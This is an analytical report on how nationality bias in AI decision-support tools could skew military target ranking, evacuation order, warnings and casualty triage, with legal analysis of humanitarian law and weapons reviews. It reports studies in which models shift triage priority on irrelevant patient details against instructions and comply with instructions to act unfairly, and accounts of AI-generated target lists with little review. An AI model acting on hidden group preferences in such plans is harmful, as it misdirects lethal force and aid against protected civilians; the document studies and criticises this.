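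Hua and Jamieson (2022), in *Whose lives matter?*, found that people were also less averse to casualties they saw as belonging to another racial group. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Coverage of Civilian Casualties in Allied Countries Boosts Support for U.S. Involvement* describes research in which news of civilian deaths raised American support for involvement in a war only when the victims came from an allied country. Political ideology also affects how many civilian deaths people will tolerate, according to PsyPost's *Political ideology shapes views on acceptable civilian casualties in war* (2026), which covers six studies in Israel and the United States. States may also rank lives as a matter of policy. *Whose Life Is Worth More?* argues that they develop a "death hierarchy" of their soldiers, their civilians and enemy noncombatants.

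These surveys mostly asked members of the public, whereas armies train officers and employ lawyers partly to restrain such instincts. It is unclear how well the training restrains a preference for one group of foreigners over another, so nobody yet knows whether a model would be more or less biased than the staff it assists.

Human bias in these studies mostly favours the respondent's own side and its friends, so a reviewer knows which direction of bias to check for. A model's preference could favour either side and could change with the next version. Officers in a large staff also have different leanings, which may partly cancel out, whereas one model might draft every assessment and could bring the same preference to each. A model that leaned towards enemy civilians might even offset the staff's own bias, but only by chance, and a software update could remove the effect.

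### Whether numbers help or harm

The legal scholar Jessica Dorsey doubts that proportionality should depend on such systems at all. Her *Proportionality under Pressure* (2025) argues that AI tools may reduce the assessment to a calculation and push aside the judgement, ethical deliberation and legal reasoning that the law requires. She places them in a longer trend towards quantified warfare, along with casualty models, blast calculations, risk matrices and thresholds. AI adds speed and scale, and commanders who work this way may gradually lose the ability to reason about a case in its context. The software could then appear to justify an unlawful strike. *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (Dorsey and Bo, 2025) challenges the assumption that such systems merely assist people. Using Israel's reported practice since October 2023 as a case study, it argues that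 the software already takes part in identifying and nominating targets.

The opposing argument is that these tools can save civilians, and Dorsey accepts that some can. She cites a 2022 study by Larry Lewis and Andrew Ilachinski of the Center for Naval Analyses, a US research organisation, on using AI to reduce civilian harm. Geairon gives the example of an electrical substation that supplies both an army and a city. Planners without good software can say only that a blackout might affect hospitals. A model of the grid could estimate how long the power would be off, which districts would lose it, and what would happen to the water supply. The attacker would then find it harder to claim that the harm was unforeseeable. A language model could help on a smaller scale by finding the one report out of forty that mentions children sleeping in the dormitory.

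Dorsey is right that a threshold can make nine deaths feel acceptable and 11 feel like a problem. But her worry about numbers needs some qualification for nationality bias, which is most likely to enter through prose, and prose is harder to audit than arithmetic. A reviewer can do little with the phrase "limited civilian presence". If the draft instead gives an estimate of 10 people in the dormitory, the range of 10 to 30 across the reports, and the report behind each figure, the reviewer can ask why the model used the lowest.

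## How a preference could alter target prioritisation

Before anyone assesses a strike on the warehouse, someone has to choose it from the other possible targets. A headquarters usually has more targets than aircraft, so a model that helps sort the targets can affect civilians before anyone has estimated how many might die. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders could use Maven, combined with Claude, to list targets by type and rank them by strategic importance. After a strike, the system could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Klare does not say which part of the software did the ranking, so it may not have been the language model.

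Dorsey (2026) argues in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' "red lines" set a low bar, because a ban on fully autonomous weapons diverts attention from tools that help people select and prioritise targets. The criticism applies to a ranked list of targets, which such a ban would not cover because a human approves the list.

### How a target reaches the list

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out the process in US doctrine. Analysts start a folder on a site or person that may perform a function for the enemy. Once the folder holds enough detail, the site or person becomes a candidate for validation, a check that an attack would serve the commander's objectives and comply with the law and the rules of engagement. Units and agencies then nominate validated targets for a set period, and the staff merge the nominations into one prioritised list, which the commander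 approves.

To value a target, analysts consider how much the enemy depends on it and how easily the enemy could manage without it. For a fuel depot, they look at reserves held elsewhere, spare capacity, and repair time.

The list may contain more targets than the available forces can strike, so the staff draw a cut line below the last target they expect to strike. The line is an estimate, because an urgent new target can displace one above it, and spare aircraft can make it possible to strike targets below it.

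Analysts' time is limited too. Intelligence agencies can review a target further, which is called vetting, but the doctrine makes this optional and warns that vetting every target would strain their capacity. Commanders are meant to reserve it for targets with a high risk of misidentification or a possible civilian use. If a model's summary makes a site look straightforward, commanders may not request vetting, which is the best chance of a second review.

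Most of the work on collateral damage comes in the next phase, when planners match weapons to targets, although the phases can overlap. Targets may therefore be ranked before the harm is estimated. A nationality bias would then probably affect how a target's military value is described more than how expected deaths are weighted.

### Five targets and three strikes

Suppose a staff gives each of five lawful targets a score out of 100 and has aircraft for three of them. To keep the example simple, only the dormitory for workers of nationality X now stands beside the warehouse. The last column shows the scores after the model's wording has added three points to every target near people of nationality X.

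| Target | Civilians nearby | Original score | Score with a nationality effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-defence radar | None | 86 | 86 |
| Command post | Nationality Y | 79 | 79 |
| Fuel depot | Nationality Y | 71 | 71 |
| Rocket warehouse | Nationality X | 69 | 72 |
| Army truck workshop | Nationality X | 58 | 61 |

The warehouse moves from fourth place to third, and the fuel depot drops below the cut line. The workshop gains the same three points, but nothing happens to it. The number of strikes stays the same, so the danger moves from the depot's neighbours to the workers in the dormitory. Total civilian harm could go up or down, depending on how many people live near each site.

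The three points are invented, and there seems to be no public measurement of how nationality changes a model's ranking of targets. Ordinary inconsistency could also produce the same swap, because language models are inherently probabilistic (Opinio Juris, *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, 2026). A nationality effect would be a consistent shift in one direction amid that random variation, so detecting it would take more than one list.

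The law gives commanders wide freedom over the order in which they attack lawful targets, apart from the duty to choose the least harmful of several similar ones. They can properly move a target down the order because of the number of civilians nearby, but not because of those civilians' nationality.

Doctrine does, however, allow planners to consider nationality for political reasons. The Joint Chiefs of Staff ask for special care with targets that could cause diplomatic trouble, and they tell planners to estimate the diplomatic and public relations consequences of a strike. If the workers in the dormitory came from a powerful neutral state, an officer could openly move the warehouse down the target list for that reason. A model trained on documents about such decisions might do the same without being asked. Extra caution towards one group is probably lawful as long as everyone else still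 gets the full protection the law requires. But when the number of strikes is fixed, sparing the dormitory may mean bombing the depot, whose neighbours have no powerful government to object on their behalf.

### Nationality as a proxy for hostile status

All five targets in the table are lawful, so the nationality effect changes only their order. A more serious error occurs if software or staff treat a person's nationality, name, language or home district as a sign that they are a fighter. That could put a civilian on the list and risk a breach of the rule of distinction.

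A proxy can correlate with being a fighter even when nearly everyone it flags is a civilian. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 20 are fighters. All 20 speak a minority language, and so do 500 of the 980 civilians. Learning that someone speaks the language almost doubles the chance that they are a fighter, from 2% to 3.8%, but 96% of the speakers are civilians. Ranking the residents by suspicion hides this, because some of them will be at the top of the list even if each is probably a civilian.

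Armed forces used proxies long before AI. *Bias in Military Artificial Intelligence* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2024) cites research about the assumption that men of a certain age in a certain place are lawful targets. It also describes how a system could learn to recognise protected buildings mainly from Western examples, such as churches. Such a system might recognise a church in one country but miss a shrine in another, even if its data did not include nationality.

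Wolf (2025) argues in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* that the duty to verify targets applies well before an officer reviews a name. It covers the choice of which groups count as lawful targets, the method of sorting people, and the features the software uses to sort them. A force could rule out surnames or dialect when it chooses the features. That safeguard is weaker with a language model, which reads whole reports and doesn't need a list of features. A surname in a report can influence the model's output even if nobody selected surnames as evidence.

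#### When nationality is evidence

In a war between states, nationality can be legitimate evidence when it helps to identify the enemy's armed forces. An aircraft whose markings show that it belongs to the enemy's air force is a military objective. A uniform or a military identity card can show that someone belongs to the enemy's army. The language of an intercepted radio message may help an analyst work out which army sent it.

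Each of these cases depends on whether the person is a member of the enemy's forces. A foreigner who serves in the enemy's army is a combatant, while a teacher with the enemy's passport is a civilian. If the same inference would also identify the teacher as a combatant, it rests on evidence of her nationality, which is weak evidence of membership. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

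Nationality can also protect people. US doctrine gives embassies of countries outside the conflict as an example of sites that belong on the no-strike list, so deleting every reference to nationality from the data could remove a reason not to strike a building.

Doubtful cases are harder because states have disagreed about the presumption of civilian status in Additional Protocol I. In a reservation to NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021), the United States denied that customary law contains this presumption and argued that such a presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. The Pentagon's law of war manual, revised in July 2023, now tells commanders to presume protection unless the available information indicates a military objective. The dispute matters less for the minority language than it may seem, because NATO defines positive identification as giving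 "reasonable certainty" that something is a valid military objective, and 3.8% is far below that.

#### A place with an old label

The strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February shows how a target's location can be misleading. The school had once been part of a military base. According to Klare, the attack killed more than 170 people, most of them children, and a preliminary US assessment found that intelligence maps did not show the school's conversion to civilian use. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that investigators also found that a note from an intelligence analyst had been missed and that systems did not communicate with each other.

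It remains unclear whether AI contributed. Klare describes an assessment that the site had entered an AI-generated list without adequate supervision, but also cites officials who told The New York Times that human error was more likely than new technology. These accounts contain no evidence of a nationality effect. They do show that a site can remain labelled as an apparently lawful target after the facts have changed, and that someone can know of the change without that knowledge reaching the list. A model that accurately summarised the old maps would have repeated the mistake.

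### Lavender and Gospel

Israel's Lavender is the best-known software that rates people as possible targets. According to an April 2024 +972 Magazine account summarised by Wolf, Lavender gave most residents of Gaza a rating from 1 to 100 and proposed anyone above a threshold as an operative of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. An officer then checked only that the person was male, on the grounds that the groups had no known female operatives. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", reportedly alerted operators when the person arrived home, where an attack would follow.

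If this account is accurate, the only mistake the review could catch would be a woman with a high rating. A civilian man with a high rating would pass every time. Lowering the threshold would add more such men, and the review would still miss them.

Israel's use of Lavender and Gospel to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza is well established, but how carefully people reviewed the results is disputed. Israel says its forces verify these targets as they would without AI. Wolf notes that the factual basis of the magazine's account is contested and uses it only as an illustration. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, judge that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that the way Israel used Lavender reflected how much uncertainty its commanders had chosen to accept.

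That correction does not remove the problem, because an officer who takes an hour to apply a permissive rule may approve the same people as one who takes 20 seconds. More careful officers would help only if the rule let them reject a weak case.

Less is publicly known about Gospel, which recommends buildings and other sites rather than people. Neither system is known to rely on a language model, so neither is evidence of how such a model treats different nationalities. A nationality effect would also be hard to find in Gaza, because almost everyone there is Palestinian and nationality could hardly separate fighters from civilians. Lavender is still relevant because its score reportedly largely determined who was targeted, and human review added little.

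Maven's early use in Somalia is another example that does not involve language models. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the system reduced civilian harm there. Harm rose when US forces introduced Maven, which does not prove that Maven caused the rise but is a reason to doubt that AI targeting is automatically more careful.

### How far people follow machine advice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice more than its accuracy justifies, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject such advice when it deserves trust. Both can be deadly. Errors in the Patriot missile system's automated identification and tracking contributed to two accidents in 2003 that killed three people. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 after rejecting what Kahn and colleagues describe as the combat system's correct identification of a civilian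 airliner.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on a task in which nationality was legitimate evidence. Participants saw a partly hidden aircraft for seven or ten seconds and decided whether it belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. They could then change their answer after receiving advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, that was randomly right or wrong. Horowitz and Kahn also varied whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing, and in some rounds they gave no advice.

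People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. With AI advice, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with a little more, and 16% for those with the most. People who had done well during practice were also less likely to change. These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure the advice's influence rather than how often it did harm.

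In 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier study. They looked at the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%. As shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, including those in which it was right, the figures are 3.9% and 9.0%. Cadets also changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, while the description made little difference to how often the public changed theirs.

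The study's report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials probably makes them seem more distrustful than they were. The number of trials is about what one would expect if the researchers had counted every easier round with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to change their answer.

The result for cadets is encouraging, but it may not hold in a working headquarters. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the study could not establish that their training caused the difference. Horowitz said in Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) that the cadets' training is probably not representative of the wider military currently.

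The study's design matters more, because participants made their own judgement before they saw any advice, whereas an officer with a ranked list may see the ranking first. The aircraft task also had a correct answer that most participants could check in seconds, but an officer can't tell from a picture whether a warehouse deserves 69 points or 72.

### Whether human review would correct the effect

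Review should work best when someone can check the proxy. If a summary calls a man a fighter and the underlying reports mention only his language and his street, a careful officer can see the gap and reject the nomination, provided the summary includes its evidence and the officer has time to read it. US forces struck an average of about 340 targets a day in the first 38 days of the war with Iran. Spending an hour independently checking each target would have taken 43 people working eight-hour days. Some of that checking presumably happened before the war, but a system that produces new lists within minutes can create more work than a small cell can do.

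Officers are less likely to correct a tilt in the ranking. Both scores for the warehouse are defensible, so there is no obvious mistake, and a reviewer who agrees with the higher score has not necessarily shown automation bias. Reviewers also tend to concentrate on targets above the cut line, the ones aircraft will attack, so they might not ask why the fuel depot fell to fourth place. Kahn and colleagues tested only whether people followed bad advice, so they could not measure this kind of error, in which people fail to act because the system did not prompt them.

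A system's good record can make reviewers less watchful. Earlier research cited by Kahn and colleagues found more automation bias when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. If a model is right about radars and command posts all week, reviewers may trust its ranking of the warehouse more than they should.

In an online fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information. They also put in less effort when the AI was confident. An officer reviewing a target ranking who reacted in the same way might overrule a good ranking when she had a strong opinion and barely examine a poor one when she had no opinion. If she shared the model's prejudice, her review would confirm its effect on the ranking. An officer with the opposite leaning might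 remove that effect or overcorrect.

Human review is therefore worth having, particularly against proxies, but a reviewer's signature on the target list is weak evidence that someone has removed a nationality effect. The experiments don't test this directly, because none of them gave reviewers advice skewed by nationality.

### How small effects add up

Plain errors that get past review can accumulate over a campaign. A reviewer who follows 8.3% of wrong recommendations, as the cadets did, will probably reject any particular one. But over 20 wrong recommendations, the chance of following at least one is about 82%, if each decision is independent. Better training lowers that chance, but a faster system can raise it by giving the same person more recommendations to review.

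A preference could also tilt the ranking consistently. Suppose a headquarters receives 300 nominations a day, half near civilians of nationality X and half near civilians of nationality Y. The scores in each group are spread evenly from 0 to 100, and there are aircraft for 100 strikes. A fair ranking would send 50 strikes to each group. If the model adds three points to every target near civilians of nationality X, about 52 strikes go to that group and 48 to the other.

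Nobody would notice the tilt on a single day, since chance alone could often shift the split by five. Over 38 days, it would move roughly 85 strikes from sites near people of one nationality to sites near people of the other. By then, an auditor who knew that the split should have been even could probably detect the tilt. In a real war, however, nobody knows the right split, because military sites are not spread evenly among nationalities.

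The example overstates the harm if targets below the cut line are considered again the next day. If the force eventually attacks everything on its list, the preference changes only the order of the attacks. That order can still matter to people nearby, because a week later families might have left or the war might have ended.

Examining a single target list could understate the harm, because each list influences the next. If the staff strike more sites near people of nationality X, they will probably fly more surveillance there to assess the damage. The extra reports could produce more nominations, even if there are just as many military sites near people of nationality Y. Blanchard and Bruun note that bias can influence where, and against whom, armed forces use AI in the first place. Auditors might later find good evidence for every nomination near people of nationality X, but miss the sites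 near people of nationality Y that nobody had looked for.

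## How a preference could alter evacuation, warnings and medical care

A headquarters in wartime also decides whom to help, and in what order. It may fly its own citizens home, move civilians out of a threatened town, warn people near a target, and take the wounded to hospital. A language model could help draft all of these plans from similar lists of names, nationalities, locations and medical needs. But the legal rules on nationality differ by task, so a priority based on nationality that is lawful in one plan can be unlawful in another.

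| Task | Governing rule | Can nationality set the order? |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuating a state's own citizens from abroad | The law of armed conflict sets no order | Yes, citizens can go first |
| Moving civilians away from fighting | Additional Protocol I, Article 58(a); customary Rule 24 | No |
| Warning civilians before an attack | Additional Protocol I, Article 57(2)(c); customary Rule 20 | No |
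| Treating and evacuating the wounded | First Geneva Convention, Article 12; Additional Protocol I, Article 10; customary Rules 109 and 110 | No, only medical reasons count |

### Where the law allows a preference

The Fourth Geneva Convention comes closest to regulating a state's evacuation of its own citizens in Articles 35 and 36, which cover foreigners who want to leave a country at war. They may leave unless their departure would be contrary to that country's national interests. The country of destination normally pays for the journey from the border, and the warring states can make special agreements to repatriate their nationals. These articles are based on the assumption that states bring their own people home, and they do not require a state to disregard nationality when it fills seats on an evacuation aircraft. A planner can therefore put citizens first, preferably through a written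 instruction that everyone can see. That does not justify letting a model's hidden preference affect how it ranks foreigners for the spare seats, although domestic law is more likely than the law of armed conflict to forbid this.

A party to a conflict has less freedom when it moves civilians under its control away from the fighting. Article 58 of Additional Protocol I requires it to try, to the maximum extent feasible, to remove them from the vicinity of military objectives. In occupied territory, Article 49 of the Fourth Geneva Convention also bans forcible transfers but permits an evacuation that the population's safety demands. Article 58 sets no order of departure, so the objection to preferring one nationality comes from reading it together with the customary ban on adverse distinction. Henckaerts's *List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law* also includes the duty to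 remove civilians, though it only "arguably" applies in civil wars. Planners can still favour people for other reasons. For example, Article 17 of the Fourth Convention singles out the sick, the elderly, children and maternity cases for removal from besieged areas.

Article 38 of the Fourth Convention gives foreign residents a more specific right to leave a danger area to the same extent as nationals. But Article 4 excludes citizens of a neutral state that has normal diplomatic representation in the country at war. Migrant workers from such a state, whom a hurried plan could easily overlook, would have to rely on the more general rules. Under Article 63 of the Protocol, an occupier can't require the local civil defence organisations that run warnings, evacuations and rescues to give priority to its own nationals. An occupier that made them follow a planning tool with that priority built in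 would breach Article 63.

The duty to give effective advance warning applies regardless of nationality. An attacker can't warn shopkeepers beside a rocket warehouse but skip workers in a dormitory because of where they come from. Circumstances that excuse a failure to warn, such as an attack that depends on surprise, would normally rule out warning either group. The attacker can lawfully use different methods for each group, such as phone calls to the shopkeepers and loudspeakers at the dormitory, if both work.

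The rule is strictest for the wounded. Until 1929, versions of the convention on wounded soldiers named nationality as the only forbidden ground of distinction, and states added others in 1949. Article 12 of the First Geneva Convention now allows only "urgent medical reasons" to decide the order of treatment. Article 10 of the Protocol extends the principle to wounded civilians, and Henckaerts's Rule 109 also bans adverse distinction in searching for and evacuating the wounded. Chatham House, a policy institute in London, points out that the protection is the same for a party's own wounded and the enemy's. A commander can't send his own lightly wounded soldiers out on the first helicopter and leave behind a prisoner who is bleeding to death. The prisoner's nationality may affect which hospital he goes to and whether guards travel with him, but it should not affect how soon he leaves.

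### From priorities to seats, routes and departure times

Planning software can turn priorities into a timetable by giving each possible plan a score and searching for the best one. In a simple version, each person has a weight w and a need n, and v is the value of the seat that the plan gives them, which is higher for an earlier departure. The software adds up

w × n × v

for everyone and looks for the largest total that fits the available seats. The result always puts the people with the highest w × n on the earliest departure.

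Suppose 100 civilians of nationality X and 100 of nationality Y must leave a town, and the two groups have the same needs. One convoy with 100 seats leaves in the morning and another in the evening. If everyone has the same weight and staff break ties by lot, each group gets 50 morning seats on average. The table shows what happens when everyone of nationality Y has a weight of 1.05 instead of 1.

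| How the staff record need | Morning seats for X | Morning seats for Y |
|---|---|---|
| The same score for everyone | 0 | 100 |
| Three bands scored 3, 2 and 1, with 20, 60 and 20 people from each group | 20 | 80 |
| A fine scale, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 | 49 | 51 |

The extra 5% breaks every tie in favour of nationality Y. With three bands, the people in greatest need still leave first whatever their nationality, but the other 60 seats all go to people of nationality Y in the middle band. Ties hardly occur on the fine scale, where even a weight of 2 would leave 33 morning seats for nationality X. The size of a preference is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a plan. Broad bands are easy to apply under pressure, which is a good reason to use them, but they produce many ties that a small preference can decide.

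The delay matters most if the road closes. If fighting has a one-in-five chance of stopping the evening convoy, the three-band plan would strand an average of 16 people of nationality X and four of nationality Y, while an even split would strand ten of each. Both plans strand 20 people on average, so an officer who compares them by the number of people moved would not notice the disparity.

Evacuation routes can shift in the same way. Suppose a bus must collect 40 people of nationality X from one street and 39 of nationality Y from another, and the people at the second stop wait an extra half-hour. Collecting the 40 first gives the shortest total wait. If the system gives people of nationality Y a weight of 1.05, the 39 count as almost 41, and the bus goes to them first.

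When a state evacuates its own citizens, it could properly instruct a decision-support tool to favor them. The risk is that a staff later uses the same tool to evacuate a town and nobody resets the preference.

A language model would probably not do this arithmetic, since ordinary optimisation software is better suited to it. The model would more likely read reports and messages and turn them into needs, bands or weights. *DecisionFlow* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which a language model does the whole job. It lists the facts relevant to each option, gives them weights, discards those with low weights, adds up the rest and chooses the option with the highest total. Three people checked 80 of its cases and found that it was least accurate at scoring and discarding. In one case, the model calculated totals of 1.26 and 1.17 and then chose the lower one. A reader could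 catch that mistake because both totals are in the output. Another error listed in the paper, a score of 0.95 that overrated the benefit of evacuating a wounded officer, would be harder to notice.

### What triage studies have found

Triage means sorting patients by urgency when there are too few staff or vehicles to help everyone at once. The military datasets on triage were not designed to find a nationality effect. For *Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024), Hu, Ray and colleagues wrote 62 scenarios, some set in field hospitals and others in civilian emergencies, with funding from DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. In one, a medic with an inexperienced assistant receives six casualties and must choose between giving all of them moderate care and giving three of them the best care. Each answer represents a high or low level of a trait such as risk aversion, utilitarianism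 or fairness. Only six scenarios concern fairness, too few to support much of a conclusion, and the models (Falcon, Mistral and Llama 2) are long out of date.

*DecisionFlow* expanded this dataset to 200 cases. Its definition of "low fairness" is worrying in a military setting, because it describes an algorithm that may give priority to patients from its own group or unit, or to those of high social status. Favouring one's own unit among the wounded would breach Article 10 of the Protocol. A model scores well by following whichever instruction it receives. When told to show a low level of a trait, GPT-4o complied in 22% of cases if it answered directly and in 68% with the new method, averaged over all six traits. Chen, Wang and colleagues describe the smaller gap between "high" and "low" scores as a reduction in bias. That is a reasonable aim for research into how experts differ, but here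 a model counts as less biased partly because it is more willing to be unfair when instructed.

*A doctrine-grounded visual question answering dataset for Tactical Combat Casualty Care* (2026) pairs images with questions based on battlefield medical doctrine. It is probably better suited to testing a model's knowledge of treatment than to testing whether the model favors some patients over others.

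#### Evidence from civilian hospitals

Studies of civilian emergency departments come closer to a country swap test, because they change a detail about the patient and keep the illness the same. *From Promising Capability to Pervasive Bias* (2025) has the clearest results on ethnicity. GPT-4o-mini gave Native Hawaiian women an average score of 2.38 and white men 3.05, where a lower score means more urgent. White men were the least favoured group across all the models. Step-by-step reasoning consistently reduced the bias, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed very little even without it. The direction of the bias resembles that of GPT-4o's forced choices, which put American lives last, but these are old models, and a patient's race in an American hospital differs from nationality in a war.

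*Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (Aljohani, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of ten open models on 352 children's emergency cases. The models rated each case on a five-level urgency scale, then rated it again with one added line about, for example, the child's race or need for an interpreter. Although the prompt instructed the models to ignore such details, MedGemma-27B-Text, a medical model from Google, kept its original rating only 28% of the time when the added line was about race or language, and GPT-OSS-120B did so only 47% of the time.

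These figures overstate the bias because they count any change after any added line. In the basic version of Qwen2.5-7B, stating that the family spoke English changed 19% of ratings and stating that they needed an interpreter changed 26%, so much of the instability seems to come from adding a line at all. The direction of the changes is better evidence that the content matters, since the English line mostly made ratings less urgent and the interpreter line mostly made them more urgent. After Aljohani and colleagues trained the same model further on about 117,000 triage cases, each line changed only 5–6% of ratings. The retrained model still gave a more urgent rating in every case when the added line described a seizure, so it had not simply learned to ignore added text.

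The number of changed ratings can also be misleading, as *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) shows for gender. Swapping the patient's gender changed Nemotron-3-Super's rating in 43.8% of pairs, but the changes went only slightly more in one direction than the other. DeepSeek-V3.1 changed its rating in just 12% of pairs, yet it underrated the urgency of women's cases about twice as often as men's. An erratic model endangers every patient, but DeepSeek's pattern is more serious for adverse distinction because its errors fall mainly on one group.

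#### How cautious a model is, and for whom

Two models can agree about how ill a patient is and still recommend different things. Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*, asked models for the probability that a patient needed emergency care and, in a separate query, for a recommendation. Comparing the answers let them estimate R, the cost that a model implicitly assigns to a missed emergency relative to an unnecessary referral. A consistent decision-maker refers the patient when the probability is above

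1 / (R + 1)

so a higher R means more caution. The models were all good at ranking patients by risk, but their values of R varied substantially, and the amount of reasoning also changed them. Stating the desired ratio in the prompt moved capable models towards it, though the Claude models moved less than the prompt specified.

The formula used by Yamin and colleagues shows how a preference could affect an evacuation even when the diagnosis is fair, although they did not vary nationality. Suppose a model's R is 9 for patients of nationality Y and 4 for patients of nationality X. It would send a helicopter for Y patients when the probability of a life-threatening injury is above 10%, but for X patients only when it is above 20%. At a probability of 15%, it would evacuate only the Y patient, and a doctor who checked only the medical assessments would find nothing wrong because they would be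 identical.

#### How far the hospital results transfer

The hospital studies show that a model can change a patient's priority because of an irrelevant detail, even when the prompt tells it to ignore that detail. This weakness could well carry over to military medicine, but the size and direction of the changes probably won't, because the studies varied race, sex, language and social circumstances rather than nationality, and a children's hospital does not treat enemy patients. The models also rated one patient at a time. In a mass-casualty event, many patients compete for a few evacuation places, so a shift of one priority level in either direction could decide who is evacuated.

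Military medical staff have more reason than civilian hospital staff to record patients' nationality. The standard US request for medical evacuation includes a line for patients' nationality and status, partly so that the crew knows whether it is collecting prisoners. Hiding nationality from a model that reads these requests would therefore take some redesign.

### Poor service in some languages

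A model with no preference between nationalities could still give a group worse service if it handles the group's language badly. Blanchard and Bruun include flawed assessments of humanitarian needs among the possible consequences of bias in military AI, and poor language handling is an obvious way for such flaws to arise.

Suppose that 100 households of each nationality send messages before an evacuation, and that 30 in each group have an urgent medical need. The model identifies 27 of the urgent messages in Y's language but only 18 in X's, perhaps because it misses the local word for insulin. If the staff reserve 45 seats for urgent cases, every household on the model's urgent list gets one, but the list omits 12 urgent households of nationality X and three of nationality Y. This happens even though the system weights both nationalities equally. An officer checking the list would not find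 the problem, because every household on it does have an urgent need.

Ordinary errors can also make a warning fail. "Leave before six" might become "leave at six", or the warning might give a street name that nobody in the dormitory uses. Such errors can distort the proportionality assessment, because staff may lower the casualty estimate if they expect people to leave. In the warehouse example, 20 people in the dormitory at night meant eight expected deaths. If staff assume that the warning will persuade 90% of them to leave, the estimate drops to 0.8. But if the workers couldn't understand the warning, all 20 may still be inside.

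Rule 88 and the Protocol's Article 9, on the wounded, both list language as a prohibited ground of distinction. A government lawyer could reply that a bad translation isn't a distinction "based on" language, since nobody chose to treat those people worse. The duty to warn gives a stronger argument because it requires the warning itself to be effective. A staff with only minutes to act might still argue that circumstances did not permit a better warning, but that argument is much weaker for a staff that had a day to prepare and an interpreter available.

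Changing only the nationality in an English prompt would not reveal any of this, because the model reads both versions equally well. The interpreter line in the children's triage study has the same limit, since it described a language barrier in English. Earlier multilingual tests show that the language of a question can change a model's judgements, but rating a university is a very different task from understanding a frightened text message in a regional dialect. A language problem also needs a different remedy from a nationality preference. A fluent speaker can make a warning readable, but she can't tell from the text whether the plan gave the dormitory two hours to leave and the houses six.

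## Legal reviews and the duties that apply without one

A nationality effect would be easiest to deal with before a headquarters started to rely on the model. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I already requires a check at that stage for new weapons. When a state studies, develops, acquires or adopts "a new weapon, means or method of warfare", the state must determine "whether its employment would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited" by the Protocol or by any other rule of international law that applies to that state.

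Lawyers disagree about whether this wording covers software that drafts a casualty estimate or assigns seats on a convoy. Even if it does not, other duties could require commanders and planners to look for bias.

### What Article 36 requires

The duty to review falls on the state, but the Protocol does not specify who should carry out the review. Some states reportedly have standing committees. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, accepts that a single official, or even a commander with a legal adviser, could do it. He doubts this would work in the field for complex AI, because a reviewer has to understand how developers trained and tested the system and may need the supplier's help.

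A state's duty to review a new capability begins when it studies the capability and lasts until the capability enters service. A light review is enough for an early study, but development usually calls for a more thorough one. A state that buys a system cannot rely on the seller's assurances or on another government's review, and Britain conducts its own review even when foreign forces already use the equipment. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* (2025) adds that civilian software should undergo review when a state acquires it for use in conflict. A ministry can easily miss that moment if it buys a chatbot for routine office work and its staff later start pasting in intelligence reports.

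Reviewers must apply all the international law that binds their state, which can include human rights and environmental law. They consider the normal or expected use of a system and need not anticipate every misuse. The expected use of a rifle is fairly obvious, but someone has to find out how officers use a chatbot.

A state's finding in a legal review has no binding force internationally, according to the rapporteur of the committee that drafted the review provision, whom the legal scholar Dustin Lewis cites in a 2019 post on the ICRC's blog. Two allies could therefore review the same model and reach different conclusions.

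### How many states carry out reviews

Article 36 binds more than 170 states, but fewer than 20 were known to conduct reviews, according to a 2019 article that Buchan cites. States often keep reviews secret, so the true number could be higher. Even so, many parties to the Protocol probably do not comply with Article 36.

This makes it harder to argue that Article 36 has become customary law, which would also bind states outside the Protocol. Another difficulty is the Baxter paradox. When nearly every state has joined a treaty, few remain whose behaviour could show what states feel obliged to do without it. Among the non-parties, only Israel and the United States are known to review weapons. The United States does so as policy and has expressly denied that Article 36 reflects customary law. Israel has called reviews the best way for a state to ensure that it uses only lawful means of warfare,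 but has not called them a customary duty. On this evidence, the case for a customary rule identical to Article 36 is weak.

Common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions is a more promising basis, because every state is a party to them. It obliges states "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. The ICRC has said that a duty to review new weapons also follows from this article. *Legal review of cyber weapons, means and methods of warfare*, from CCDCOE, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, describes such a duty as arguably binding on all states. Buchan agrees that states must check new means of warfare before using them, but thinks this duty is narrower than the one in Article 36, because it does not begin at the study stage and requires reviewers to apply only the law of armed conflict.

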